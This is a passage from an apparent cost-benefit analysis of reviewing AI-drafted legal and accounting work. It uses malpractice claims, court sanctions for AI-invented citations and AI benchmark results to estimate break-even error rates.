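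A person checking a draft could see only some of these errors, such as misapplied law, clerical errors and mistakes in arithmetic, which together make up about 14% of the claims. A missed deadline may leave no draft to check, and a conflict of interest usually arises before anyone starts writing. A firm that stopped reading AI drafts would therefore increase its risk of only some kinds of claim. If it also let an AI system work out filing deadlines unreviewed, it would risk the most common kind of claim in the table.

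The cost of a claim also depends on the area of law. Paid claims in Missouri averaged $264,081 of indemnity in business and commercial law, $120,356 in family law and $73,508 in real estate. These averages don't carry over well to other states. Real estate, estates, trusts and probate together produced 16% of Missouri's indemnity over the ten years. In *Claims Down, Costs Up*, Beier reports that the same areas produced 78% of one Wisconsin insurer's claim costs in 2024, and attributes this partly to rising property values. In Kentucky, the malpractice insurer LMICK (2024) reports that 35% of its 2023 claims came from lawyers representing injured people, compared with 16% in the American Bar Association's national figures.

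### Oregon's near-census

Missouri does not require lawyers to carry malpractice insurance (Schwartz and Sableman, 2024, *Considerations for buying legal malpractice insurance*), so its figures leave out uninsured lawyers. Oregon requires lawyers in private practice to buy basic cover from a single body, the Professional Liability Fund (PLF), so its records cover nearly all of them. The PLF's *2023 Annual Report* shows 628 new claims among 7,053 lawyers, or 89 per 1,000. However, about a fifth of the files the fund closes are not claims but cases where it only represents a lawyer who has been subpoenaed or has to testify. Without them, claim frequency is closer to 72 per 1,000.

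The average file that closed in 2023 cost $22,956, with $12,644 in indemnity and $10,313 in expenses. That is less than a third of the Missouri average of about $77,000. The fund's count includes many small files, and its basic coverage limits what it can pay. The PLF's *Who We Are* gives the 2026 limit as $300,000 per claim for indemnity and defense together, plus $75,000 for defense alone. Only about a quarter of the lawyers bought higher limits through the fund in 2023.

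Every Oregon lawyer in private practice pays the same basic price for this cover, $3,500 in 2026. In 2023 the fund set aside $13.3 million for settlements and defense, or about $1,900 per lawyer. If a lawyer handles 300 matters a year, as in the earlier example, that is $6.30 a matter. Under the rule for premiums, dropping a $50 review saves money only while insured losses stay below about nine times their present level, compared with 5.2 times for the lawyer who paid $6,000.

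Between 2019 and 2023, the fund closed about 15 files a year for every 100 solo lawyers and two for every 100 lawyers in firms with more than 40 lawyers. Each file from the larger firms cost about two and a half times as much. Solo lawyers usually have nobody to read their drafts, which could explain some of the difference in the number of files. They may also do more of the work that attracts claims, such as divorces, so the comparison can't show how many claims a second reader would prevent.

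The fund also pays to undo some errors before they become claims. It attempted 379 such repairs over the five years, and 337 of them eliminated the claim or limited the damage. A repair cost $13,197 on average, compared with $23,122 for other files. Some errors that a reviewer misses can therefore still be fixed, but fixing them after the work has gone out costs far more than correcting a draft.

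### Large firms

The Attorneys' Liability Assurance Society, the mutual insurer of larger firms, has far fewer claims per lawyer than Oregon's fund. Baker and Swedloff put the rate at 7.5 substantial claims per 1,000 lawyers in 2013. This excludes claims the insurer initially classified as meritless, so some of the gap comes from the definition. Losses averaged $1.43 million per claim in securities work and $165,000 in litigation. Litigation produced about 40% of the claims, but most of the losses came from errors in transactions, mainly general corporate work.

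Small firms' claims are much cheaper. Baker and Swedloff found that insurers spent less than $1,000 on expenses in 64% to 70% of them.

### Break-even rates for three documents

At an assumed $300 an hour, $50 buys ten minutes of a lawyer's time, enough to read a short court filing of about 2,400 words once. If every material error in such a filing led to an average paid Missouri claim, each error would cost about $207,000, including expenses. If the review caught 70% of these errors, it would break even at an error rate of 50 / (0.7 × 207,000), or about 1 in 2,900 filings.

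But few errors lead to a paid claim. Suppose 2% do, an estimate based on the medical studies because there are no comparable legal ones. The private loss per error then falls to about $4,100, and the break-even rate rises to 1.7%, or 1 in 58. Insurers also defend about two unpaid claims for every paid one. If those claims also came from material errors, the break-even rate would fall only slightly, to 1 in 65.

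For a deal document, such as an agreement to buy a company, the same calculation assumes 30,000 words, which take about two hours to read, at a cost of $600. A paid claim costs $334,000, the sum of Missouri's average indemnity and average expenses in business and commercial law. For a routine client letter, a five-minute check costs $25 and a paid claim costs $84,000, based on Missouri's figures for clerical errors. Both expense averages include unpaid claims, so they probably understate the cost of defending a paid one.

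The total loss from an error also includes the client's uncompensated harm. Nobody has measured this harm, so we assume that an error that never leads to a payment costs the client a tenth of the average indemnity for that kind of document. That tenth is $16,400 for the filing, $26,400 for the deal document and $7,600 for the letter.

| | Short court filing | Deal document | Routine letter |
|---|---|---|---|
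| Review cost | $50 | $600 | $25 |
| Cost of a paid claim | $207,000 | $334,000 | $84,000 |
| Private loss per error | $4,100 | $6,700 | $1,700 |
| Break-even rate, private loss | 1 in 58 | 1 in 8 | 1 in 47 |
| Total loss per error | $20,300 | $32,600 | $9,100 |
| Break-even rate, total loss | 1 in 280 | 1 in 38 | 1 in 260 |
| Break-even rate if every error led to a paid claim | 1 in 2,900 | 1 in 390 | 1 in 2,300 |

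The deal document has the highest private break-even error rate, 1 in 8 for the whole document, only because it takes so long to read. For each ten minutes of reading, the rate is about 1 in 94, which is stricter than for the filing. A lawyer who has no time to read the whole deal document could spend the first half hour on the price, the payment terms and the clauses that decide who pays if something goes wrong.

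At a large firm, the deal document needs more care. If a claim costs $1.43 million, the average for securities work, and the review still costs $600, the private break-even rate is about 1 in 33. The letter may need less care because a lawyer can often correct it by sending another. If only 0.2% of its errors led to a paid claim, the private break-even rate would be about 1 in 5.

### Who bears the difference

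The filing's break-even rate is fifty times higher when 2% of errors lead to a paid claim than when all of them do. In some of the other 98%, the opposing lawyer points out the error or a court clerk rejects the filing, and the only loss is the time it takes to redo the work. Other errors cost the client a few thousand dollars, too little to sue over. A client may also accept a poor settlement without ever learning that her lawyer overlooked a stronger argument.

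If a firm is insured, its insurer pays most of the $4,100 private loss, and clients bear nearly all of the loss beyond that. If every error did as much harm as the average paid claim and only 2% of clients recovered anything, clients would be left with about $161,000 of loss per error. The break-even rate on total loss would then be about 1 in 2,300. This case is extreme because clients with large losses are the most likely to sue. The true break-even rate for the filing is probably between 1 in 2,300 and the private rate of 1 in 58, depending on how much harm ordinary errors do.

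People other than clients also lose money. About a quarter of Missouri's claims came from non-clients, who can include people left out by a badly drafted will. Insurers paid 92 of these 359 claims.

Oregon's records allow a rough check on whether 2% of material errors lead to a paid claim. About 29% of the fund's closed files ended in a payment to a claimant, which implies one paid claim a year for every 39 lawyers, or one per 11,700 matters if each lawyer handles 300 a year. At that rate, about one matter in 230 contains an uncaught material error if 2% of such errors lead to a paid claim, and about one in 23 if only 0.2% do. Many lawyers would find either result believable, so the check can't narrow the range much. If the share is 0.2%, a firm that counted only its claims would stop checking its short filings once fewer than about one in six contained a material error.

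### Very large claims and the first claims about AI

The average claim understates the risk in the biggest deals. For its 2026 survey, the insurance broker EPIC questioned claims executives at 13 legal malpractice insurers that together cover more than 80% of the 200 largest US law firms. *More claims, bigger losses, new tech risks* (Sullivan, 2026) reports that nine of the 13 insurers had set aside more than $100 million for at least one claim in the previous two years, and that two had paid more than that on a claim. Only one of the 15 claims of this size seems to have come from litigation.

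Such claims are rare, but they can make up most of the average loss per error. If one in 10,000 material errors in deal documents led to a $100 million claim, that would add $10,000 to the loss per error, more than the $6,700 from ordinary claims. The private break-even rate would fall from 1 in 8 to about 1 in 19. A small firm could not pay such a claim and would not be insured for it, so the client would bear most of the loss.

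Eight of the 13 insurers EPIC surveyed said claims had become more frequent over the past year, and seven said they had seen more AI-related claims. The survey's author told Snape (*AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds*) that in earlier surveys, insurers were worried about AI and asked law firms about it but weren't seeing claims involving it.

These answers count insurers rather than claims, so an insurer that had one AI-related claim last year and three this year counts the same as one that went from ten to 100. The published summaries omit what makes a claim AI-related, what the claims cost, and whether anyone had reviewed the work. EPIC sells insurance to law firms, which gives it a reason to stress new risks. The survey is good evidence that AI-related claims now exist, but it can't be used to estimate how often AI work leads to a claim or the loss per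 error.

The rise in all claims may not extend to small firms either. Beier's Wisconsin insurer had half as many claims in 2024 as in 2016, although each cost more to defend and resolve. Its figures end before the period EPIC asked about, so both findings could be true even of the same kind of firm.

### Sanctions for invented citations

Courts can punish a lawyer for an error even if the client never complains. The best-known examples are filings that cite court decisions an AI system made up. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public list of rulings in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on such material, plus a few in which the use of AI was only alleged. The list had 712 entries in December 2025, with five or six added each day, according to Ochsner's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. By May 17, 2026, it had 1,455.

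On October 10, Charlotin's list had 2,184 entries, 1,492 of them from the United States, according to Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data. The list has therefore grown by about five entries a day since May, so the pace seems to have levelled off, although it also depends on how quickly Charlotin finds new rulings.

Lawyers were involved in 587 of the US entries. Most of the others concern people who represented themselves. Vaquill AI counted four entries involving lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October. Only 158 of the 587 record a sum of money. The median sum is $3,000, and the largest, $110,204, came from an Oregon case, *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. Some of these sums include the other side's legal fees as well as fines. Professional sanctions appear in 116 of the 587 entries, and many of the entries with neither a sum nor a sanction are warnings.

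Fines alone would justify slightly less checking than malpractice claims do. Even if every filing with an invented citation cost its lawyer $3,000 in fines, a $50 check would break even at an error rate of about 1 in 42. Adding the $4,100 of private malpractice loss lowers the break-even rate to 1 in 100. A lawyer can also look up a citation for much less than $50. If software did it for $5 and caught the same share of invented cases, the check would pay for itself on fines alone as long as at least 1 in 420 filings contained one.

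The penalty often depends on what the lawyer does after the error is found. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient had she been more forthcoming. Another federal appeals court fined two lawyers $2,500 each in June 2026 and suspended them from practicing before it for six months. In August a Florida appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations in one lawyer's filings, fined him and referred him to the bar, according to Law360 Pulse's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*. In Canada, Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) describes an order to pay costs to the regulator. An expert called the amount the highest from any Canadian court or tribunal.

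The client's case often survives AI errors in a brief. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers still win because they were right on the merits, though their credibility suffers (*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, 2026). But in one New York case, a federal judge imposed sanctions that ended the case, and in October 2026 he ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. When a lawyer represents someone else, a sanction that ends the case can harm the client far more than the lawyer.

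The list can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI or how many invented citations go unnoticed. It probably also omits many real cases that lawyers misread, because misreadings are harder to spot than invented cases.

### Clients who never sue

Suing a lawyer is hard even for a client who knows about the error. In the United States, the client usually has to show that the lawyer was careless and that the original case would otherwise have turned out better, which can mean trying the original case within the malpractice case. Of the 114 Missouri claims resolved through court proceedings, only 12 ended in a payment, and insurers spent an average of $50,848 on each of the 114.

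The clients with the most at stake may be the least able to sue. Missouri insurers closed six claims about immigration work in ten years. Five led to a payment, averaging $65,100, so the small number is little evidence that such claims are baseless. A client deported because of a faulty application may be unable to find a malpractice lawyer. Criminal cases produced 55 claims, and insurers paid only nine. In many states, a convicted client can't win a malpractice claim without first getting the conviction overturned.

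Errors in criminal work can therefore cost a lawyer very little. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that the state's highest court fined a lawyer in September 2026 because a filing in his client's appeal included police testimony that ChatGPT had invented. If nobody had noticed, an error of that kind could have affected how long the client spent in prison without appearing in an insurer's records.

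US federal law compensates wrongly convicted people for such harm, paying up to $50,000 for each year spent in federal prison, or $100,000 for each year on death row. At $50,000 a year, an error that puts a client in prison for ten years does $500,000 of harm. A two-hour check costing $600 would then break even at an error rate of about 1 in 580. Few people would accept a year in prison for $50,000, so the tolerable rate should be lower.

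## Accounting and tax work: errors-and-omissions claims and the error rates they imply

Accountants' insurers publish much less about claims than state regulators do about claims against physicians and lawyers. Most of the US figures come from two insurers, CNA and CAMICO. CNA underwrites the insurance program of the AICPA, the national association of certified public accountants (CPAs), and CNA's *Insurance for Accountants* reports more than 23,000 CPA firms as customers. CAMICO is a smaller insurer that California's CPA society founded in the 1980s. Both publish the share of claims that comes from tax work, but neither seems to publish the average cost of a claim. Estimates of the loss per error in accounting therefore rely on older figures and more guesswork than estimates for medicine or law.

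### Which services draw claims

Tax work produces most claims against US accountants. Anderson and Wolfe, who worked for the insurer CNA, report that it accounted for almost 60% of claims in CNA's program in the late 1990s. Sawyers's *Risk mitigation best practices* puts the program's figure for 2020 at about 66%. CAMICO's *Post-Tax Season Tips for Managing Risk* (2025) gives more than 60%. The pattern may not hold in the United Kingdom, where Partridge's *Top 5 professional indemnity claims for accountants in 2025* (2026), a broker's ranking without numbers, places errors in financial reporting first and tax second.

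Tax claims are usually small. Audit claims are rarer but cost more. *The Current State of Professional Liability Protection* (Raspante and Reisman, 2024) reports the same pattern in another insurance provider's data. In Anderson and Wolfe's data, audits accounted for about 16% of both firms' billings and their claims, so the difference doesn't come from audits attracting more claims relative to their billings.

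Journal of Accountancy's *Common audit claims and defenses* explains part of the cost with a case in which the auditors had done nothing wrong. A buyer acquired a company with a clean audit opinion, then discovered that the company had let its state business licenses lapse and could not operate for months. The buyer sued the auditors and the company's executives. Lawyers and experts spent several years going through the audit files before concluding that the auditors were not liable. A more careful review of the audit would not have prevented that expense. Third parties, which can include lenders, investors and buyers, brought 32% of the audit claims in CNA's program from 2021 to 2024.

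CNA's *Accountants Professional Liability Severity Drivers* lists factors that recurred over 20 years in claims on which the insurer paid at least $1 million each. Undetected theft appears for all kinds of work, including audits. Failed companies, whose bankruptcy trustees look for parties to sue, also appear, as do family trusts, whose beneficiaries never hired the accountant and feel no loyalty to her. CNA doesn't publish how many claims of this size it has paid.

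### Claim frequency, premiums and cost

CNA's *Claims Assistance* (2022) counts more than 19,000 claims and potential claims over a decade. Across 23,000 firms, that is about eight a year per 100 firms. The true claim frequency is lower, because a potential claim may be only a worried phone call. CAMICO says it keeps about 75% of potential claims from becoming actual ones. If CNA's count consisted entirely of potential claims and the same share never became actual claims, about two claims a year would remain per 100 firms.

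Two other sources give rates per person instead of per firm. The CPA Journal's *Rethinking the Purchase of Malpractice Self-Insurance* (2011) gives one claim per professional every 50 years in California and the industrialized states, and one every 120 years elsewhere. CPA Practice Advisor's *5 Ways Firms Can Better Prepare As Legal Claims Rise Against CPAs* (2015) quotes an insurer's figure of one "liability matter" a year for every 38 employees, though that term may include more than claims. These rates equal 0.8 to 2.6 a year per 100 people, well below the rate of about seven for Oregon's lawyers.

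Premiums are correspondingly low. The average CPA firm pays about 1% of its revenue for professional liability insurance, according to *An Historical Perspective of CPA Liability* (The CPA Journal, 2020), whose author works for CAMICO. Insureon, a broker that sells to small businesses, reports a median premium of $537 a year for a $1 million limit in *Accountant and CPA Insurance*. At 1% of revenue, that premium implies a practice billing less than $54,000 a year, so Insureon's customers are probably very small firms.

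The CPA Journal estimated in 2011 that roughly half of firms bought no insurance, and Fennell (2026) writes in *Reasons CPAs Get Sued and How to Help Avoid It* that many small firms still have none.

Journal of Accountancy's *Top 10 Tax Claims* (1999) has the most detailed dollar averages, which are for settlements of claims that clients brought between 1986 and 1993. The article doesn't mention defense costs. The last column shows the averages multiplied by 2.5, roughly the rise in US consumer prices since 1990.

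| Type of tax claim | Average settlement | In today's prices |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps of investment property | $47,936 | $120,000 |
| Estate tax | $30,043 | $75,000 |
| Late filing | $29,176 | $73,000 |
| State tax | $10,458 | $26,000 |
| Divorce | $10,118 | $25,000 |

The estate-tax figure is almost certainly too low now. For most of that period, the tax applied to estates above $600,000. In 2026 it applies only above $15 million, which means far fewer families need an estate-tax return, but those who need one have much more money at stake. Journal of Accountancy's *Managing CPA liability in the Great Wealth Transfer* ranks claims over estate, gift and trust returns among the most expensive that tax practitioners face.

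Defense costs make up about half the total cost of small claims, according to The CPA Journal's 2011 article, so a claim settled for $26,000 would cost about $52,000 in total.

### Errors that somebody can put right

Routine checks catch many accounting errors. Monthly reconciliation exposes duplicate payments. If a preparer leaves a client's second job off a tax return, the IRS notices when it matches the return with the employer's report. The client can then file an amended return, and a client who paid too much generally has three years from filing to claim a refund.

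Suppose a preparer's mistake lowers a client's tax by $1,500, and the IRS finds it two years later. The client owed the $1,500 all along, so it is not a loss. Interest at an assumed 7% a year comes to about $220. If the IRS treats the mistake as negligence, it adds a 20% penalty, or $300. Amending the return might take an hour of the preparer's time, worth $150. The mistake then costs about $670 in total, less than half of the unpaid tax.

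The penalties for late returns are harsher. Filing late costs 5% of the unpaid tax for each month or part of a month, up to 25%. Once an individual's return is more than 60 days late, the penalty is at least about $500, or the whole unpaid tax if that is less. Paying late adds 0.5% a month. A partnership usually owes no income tax itself, but a late partnership return costs about $250 a month for every partner. A partnership with ten partners that filed a correct return two months late would owe about $5,000.

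The IRS can also penalize a preparer who takes a position on a return without a reasonable basis in law. The penalty is $1,000 or half of her fee, whichever is greater, and the minimum rises to $5,000 if she acted willfully or recklessly. Honest mistakes usually incur neither penalty. These amounts are a minimum loss only for the errors that the IRS catches and penalizes.

A tax preparer who claims certain credits for a client, such as those for low earners and for children, has to ask the client questions and keep a record of the answers. The penalty for not doing so is about $650 for each credit, even if the client was entitled to it. A firm that let an AI system prepare such returns without anyone meeting these requirements would risk about $1,300 on a return with two of the credits, however accurate the system was.

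### Errors that an amended return can't fix

Some tax choices, called *elections*, have a deadline, and a client who misses it may lose the benefit for good. When a married American dies, the executor can pass the unused part of the estate-tax exemption to the surviving spouse, but only by filing an estate-tax return. Journal of Accountancy describes a case in which a CPA relied on an old valuation of a family business and decided that the estate was too small to need a return, but the business had grown. The return was filed late and without the election, and the widow sued for the penalties and for the extra tax that her own estate would owe.

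Estate tax takes 40% of whatever exceeds the exemption, so losing $5 million of unused exemption can cost a family $2 million. Executors of smaller estates, which don't have to file, can fix the omission for the price of a late form, because the IRS lets them make this election up to five years after the death. The estate in the example was too large to use this simple remedy because its size required it to file.

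Elections also matter in ordinary business returns. In one of the older claims, a CPA failed to make an election for a partner in a partnership and mishandled the sale of the partner's share, which cost the firm's insurer $155,000.

Missed filing deadlines made up 37% of claims in CNA's program in 2025 and 39% in 2024, although the column that reports these figures is unclear on whether they are shares of all claims or only of some tax claims. Often the client and the firm each thought somebody else was filing the return, so there was no draft to review, as with lawyers' missed deadlines.

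Financial statements cause a different problem, because outsiders act on them. Anderson and Wolfe describe an audit firm that approved a company's statements for three years while its own notes recorded worries about unsellable stock. A bank relied on those statements when it extended the company's credit. The audit firm could have corrected them afterward, but the bank had already lent the money. When the company failed, the bank recovered only about half of what it was owed. The bank settled with the auditors for about 10% of the damages, so the firm and its insurer paid far less than the bank lost.

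Thefts grow while nobody notices them. In Anderson and Wolfe's claims, the thief was typically a trusted employee who stole increasing amounts over three to six years, for a total of between $100,000 and several million dollars. CPAs face this risk even when they provide cheap services. CAMICO describes a recurring claim in which one employee of a small business receives the money, pays the bills and reconciles the bank account, while an outside CPA does basic bookkeeping that doesn't include looking for fraud. If the theft lasts about five years, most jurors expect the CPA to have noticed it.

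Auditors can sometimes avoid paying damages because their client was also at fault. Raspante and Reisman cite a suit that investors brought on behalf of the insurer AIG, alleging that its auditor had failed to detect fraud by senior officers. The trial court treated the officers' wrongdoing as the company's own and dismissed the claims. This defense reduces the auditor's loss without compensating the shareholders for theirs.

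### How often people make these errors

Paid tax preparers make many errors. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, reported on undercover visits to 19 preparers. Only two calculated the right refund. The other refunds ranged from $52 too little to $3,718 too much. The office also used random IRS audits of returns for 2006 through 2009 to estimate that 60% of returns from paid preparers contained an error, compared with 50% of returns taxpayers prepared themselves.

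Neither result measures how often accountants make material errors. Nineteen visits is a very small sample, and many paid preparers are not CPAs, since most states let anyone prepare returns for a fee. The 60% includes small errors and some that began with the client, such as a forgotten bank account or an invented deduction. People with complicated taxes are also more likely to pay for help, which could explain why paid preparers did worse. But even if only one in five of the returns with errors had a material error that was the preparer's fault, that would be 12% of all the returns.

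The usual baseline for audits comes from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Of the audits it inspected in 2024, 39% had at least one serious deficiency, down from 46% the year before. At the four largest US firms the figure was 20%. The Department of Labor found major deficiencies in 30% of the employee benefit plan audits it examined for a 2023 study.

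A deficiency means that the auditors did not gather enough evidence to support their opinion. If an auditor never tests how a company values its inventory, the audit is deficient, but the valuation may still be right. Conversely, a well-documented audit can miss a clever fraud. The board picks many audits because they look risky, so 39% overstates the deficiency rate among all audits.

The 39% figure also describes whole audits, each made up of many procedures. If inspectors look at 20 procedures per audit and deficiencies occur independently, a 39% rate per audit implies that about 1 procedure in 40 is deficient. If one deficiency in ten accompanies a wrong conclusion (a guess), about 1 procedure in 400 reaches a wrong conclusion. These procedures had already passed the firm's own review. If that review caught 70% of the wrong conclusions, about 1 procedure in 120 had one before the review.

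### Break-even rates for four tasks

Suppose an AI system does each task first and an accountant may then check it. There seem to be no published timings for checking returns or audit work, so the review times for the three longer tasks use the ratio from GDPval, where grading a task took 27% as long as doing it. A simple return that takes an hour to prepare would need 16 minutes of review, an estate-tax return that takes 20 hours would need 5.4 hours, and an audit procedure that takes four hours would need 65 minutes. A glance at one categorized payment takes an assumed 15 seconds. The assumed hourly costs are $60 for a bookkeeper, $150 for a tax preparer, $200 for an auditor and $250 for an estate specialist.

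*Categorizing a payment.* The assumed material error is a missed $200 deduction, which costs the client $44 at a 22% tax rate. Amending the return would cost more than that, so the client never gets the money back. The firm spends five minutes, or $5, correcting its ledger.

*Preparing a simple return.* The client loses the $520 of interest and penalty from the earlier example, and the firm prepares the $150 amended return for free. A small share of errors also leads to a claim, at $52,000 each. The claims data suggest this share is well below the 2% used for medicine and law. If a professional faces a claim every 50 years, and 40% of claims come from tax returns, as the 2011 article estimates, she faces a tax-return claim every 125 years, or one per 37,500 returns at an assumed 300 returns a year. If 2% of material errors led to claims, only one return in 750 would have a material error,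 which is hard to reconcile with what the IRS finds. A share of 0.2% would mean one in 75, so the calculation uses that figure, which adds about $100 to the private loss.

For an estate-tax return, the assumed error is overstating an asset's value by $250,000, which costs the heirs $100,000 in extra tax. Wealthy families have more reason to sue, so the assumed claim rate is one in ten errors. Each claim costs $150,000, of which $100,000 reimburses the heirs for the tax and $50,000 pays for legal defense.

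In an audit procedure, a material error is a wrong conclusion, such as accepting an inflated value for unsold stock. Assume that one in 100 such errors ends with a lender losing $3 million, and that the auditors settle for 10% of that loss, as in the bank's case, and spend another $300,000 on their defense.

As in the earlier sections, we assume that reviewers catch 70% of errors and that fixing a caught error costs nothing. Total loss includes any tax a client overpays, even though the government gains the same amount.

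| | Payment category | Simple return | Estate-tax return | Audit procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review cost | $0.25 | $40 | $1,350 | $220 |
| Private loss per error | $5 | $250 | $15,000 | $6,000 |
| Break-even rate, private loss | 1 in 14 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 8 | 1 in 19 |
| Total loss per error | $49 | $770 | $105,000 | $33,000 |
| Break-even rate, total loss | 1 in 140 | 1 in 13 | 1 in 54 | 1 in 105 |

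Simple returns can go unreviewed at the highest error rate, because someone can usually fix the errors and checking takes a while. But a preparer who gets 12% of returns materially wrong is still above the break-even rate on total loss, which is 1 in 13 (about 8%), so someone should check her returns. An AI system with half her error rate would fall just below break-even.

Insurance premiums are consistent with a low private loss. If a firm pays 1% of its revenue in premiums, a $300 return carries about $3 of premium. Insurers spend about 26% of premium on selling and administration, according to the 2011 article, which leaves at most $2.22 for claims and defense. A firm that stopped spending $40 per return on review would save money unless its insured losses rose to 19 times their present level. This calculation leaves out the cost of preparing amended returns for free and the revenue lost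 when clients leave.

In the card-payment example at the start, an AI system misfiled five of a company's 500 payments each month. If one in five of those errors is material, the material error rate is 1 in 500, low enough to skip the check. But if one material error in 10,000 hid a $500,000 theft that a reviewer would have noticed, the average loss per material error would double to about $99. The break-even rate would then fall to 1 in 280, and the system would still pass, but not by much. A bookkeeper who looked only at large payments and new suppliers would cover much of the theft risk in a few minutes a month.

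The audit figures are the weakest in the table, because the share of wrong conclusions that end in a large loss is a guess. If that share were one in 1,000 instead of one in 100, the break-even rate on total loss would rise to about 1 in 10. At one in 100, the human rate before review, about 1 in 120, is so close to the break-even rate that we can't tell from these figures whether checking every procedure is worthwhile. A firm would do better to concentrate its checks on the valuation of stock and on whether customers will pay what they owe. In Anderson and Wolfe's data, breaches of technical standards caused 63% of the claims from audits of unlisted clients, and most of those breaches involved one of these two areas.

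The estate-tax return has the largest loss per error, but its break-even error rate is not especially strict because reading the whole return takes most of a day. Checking only the elections takes much less time. Suppose a specialist spends ten minutes, or $42, checking them against a list and catches 70% of those the draft missed. If each missed election would cost the family $2 million, the check is worth its cost if more than about one return in 33,000 is missing one.

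## How current AI error rates compare with the break-even rates

The break-even error rates estimated so far, based on total loss, range from 1 in 13 for a simple tax return to 1 in 39,000 for a methotrexate renewal. Researchers have tested AI systems without a reviewer on work that resembles some of these tasks. The test scores can't be used directly in the break-even rule, which counts only material errors, because the tests count every departure from an answer key.

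### From test errors to material errors

Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench* (2026) shows how much an error rate depends on what counts as an error. The test has 193 research questions, most of them about US corporate income tax. Tax professionals wrote the questions, listed the points each answer should contain (about 24 on average), and marked roughly 40% of those points as essential. Claude Fable 5.1 did best of 18 models, but an AI judge found every listed point in only 49% of its answers, so it was wrong about half the time if any missing point counts as an error. Many of the incomplete answers lacked only non-essential points, however. An answer that lacks an essential point scores zero, and Fable 5.1's average score was 77.6%, so at most 22.4% of its answers lacked one.

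Two further adjustments turn a test error rate into a material error rate:

Material error rate = test error rate × share of test errors that are material × difficulty ratio

The difficulty ratio is the system's error rate in daily work divided by its error rate on the test, so it is below 1 when the test is harder than the job. If half of the answers that lacked an essential point would have harmed a client, and the system makes errors half as often on everyday questions as on the test, the material error rate is 0.224 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 1 in 18. The 0.224 was measured, but both 0.5s are assumptions.

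Omissions are harder to compare with break-even rates than false statements are. On a published sample question about state tax credits, Fable 5.1 left out a New York statute and one group of California owners who can't claim the credit. No client would lose money over the missing statute, but a client in the excluded group might. GPT-6 Astra wrote the shortest answers of any model, and only 20.7% of them covered every point. Vals AI interprets this as a sign that the model left things out more than it got them wrong. An omission does less harm when somebody else can fill the gap. A physician who asks an AI system for advice may order an obvious blood test that the answer doesn't mention, but a patient who gets the same answer directly will not.

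Answer keys and graders make mistakes too, and a test whose key is wrong 1% of the time can't show that a system errs only once in 1,000 tasks. Vals AI retired an older set of tax questions because scores had levelled off. The best score in its *TaxEval* (2026) is 80.4%. The remaining fifth may be hard questions, or the key or the grader may be wrong on some of them.

### Tax returns

The most useful test for accountants is *TaxLab*, from DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University. In the test, AI systems complete US individual tax returns for 55 invented taxpayers for the 2025 tax year. A CPA reviewed every case and its correct return. Each system gets some of the taxpayer's facts, a collection of IRS guidance, an empty return and 30 minutes. A simulated taxpayer provides the remaining facts only in answer to specific questions, so a system that doesn't notice a missing fact will get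 the return wrong.

Fable 5.1 reached the right final outcome on 81.8% of returns, the best of nine models. Claude Opus 5.5 did best on the stricter measure of getting every key field right, at 64.0%. The final outcome is closer to what a client cares about, and Fable 5.1's error rate on that measure is 18.2%, or 1 in 5.5. Because the test covered only 55 returns, the true rate could be from about 10% to 30%.

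The measured error rate is about 2.5 times the break-even rate for a simple return, which is 1 in 13 on total loss. But the cases are harder than ordinary returns because they were designed to cover 63 tax issues between them, and some of the wrong outcomes may be off by only a few dollars. If half of the wrong outcomes are material and ordinary returns produce half as many errors, the material error rate is about 4.5%, or 1 in 22, which is below break-even. However, a wrong field can leave this year's tax unchanged and still do harm later, for example by understating a loss that the client could deduct next year.

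DAPLab has no human comparison. The earlier rough estimate was that 12% of paid preparers' returns contain a material error that is the preparer's fault. Fable 5.1's rate could therefore be less than half the preparers' rate or one and a half times as high.

The stronger models' errors are also concentrated in a few tax issues. Opus 5.5 made 5.2 times as many errors on the deduction for medical and dental costs as it did on average. A firm using it could have a preparer check returns that claim this deduction and let more of the others go out unreviewed.

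Other tax tests show how much results depend on what is tested. *TaxCalcBench* (2025) supplied every input for 51 returns and tested only the calculation, so a system never had to notice a missing fact. The AI training-data company micro1 tested models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro on tax preparation and found the final values right only about one time in five. The models got the source data right about half the time, and each wrong figure made the calculations that relied on it wrong too.

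There seem to be no published error rates for late-2026 models on bookkeeping, so the break-even rate for categorizing a payment, 1 in 140, cannot yet be compared with a current error rate. However, this may be the task where a firm can most easily measure the error rate itself.

### Legal questions

The best comparison between AI systems and lawyers is more than a year old. In October 2025, Vals AI's *VLAIR* put 200 US legal research questions to three legal AI products, ChatGPT and a group of lawyers. An answer counted as accurate only if it contained no errors. Alexi, which makes one of the products, reports that its product scored 80% for accuracy and the lawyers 71%. Alexi has an interest in the result, but all four AI products scored within four points of each other, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). The AI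 products did worse on questions that covered several jurisdictions or asked for specific citations, according to *AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds*.

The closest evidence for late-2026 models is the corporate tax test, in which the best model left out an essential point in at most 22% of answers. The tax questions may well be harder than the legal study's, so the similar error rate doesn't mean that models have stopped improving.

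The lawyers' score gives another way to convert test errors into material errors. Lawyers got 29% of the questions wrong, yet Oregon's claims suggest that they leave an uncaught material error in between one in 230 and one in 23 matters. Most wrong answers in the test must therefore correspond to errors that do no harm in practice, or to questions that rarely come up. If the ratio of the AI products' material errors to lawyers' is the same as in the test, 20 to 29, the AI products make a material error in between one in 330 and one in 33 matters.

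The break-even rate for a routine client letter is 1 error in 260, so by this estimate an AI system that answers a client's legal question makes errors at between one and eight times the break-even rate. The estimate treats one letter as one matter, which pushes the rate per letter up because a matter usually raises several questions. But it is also based on errors that survived the lawyers' own checks, which pushes the rate down.

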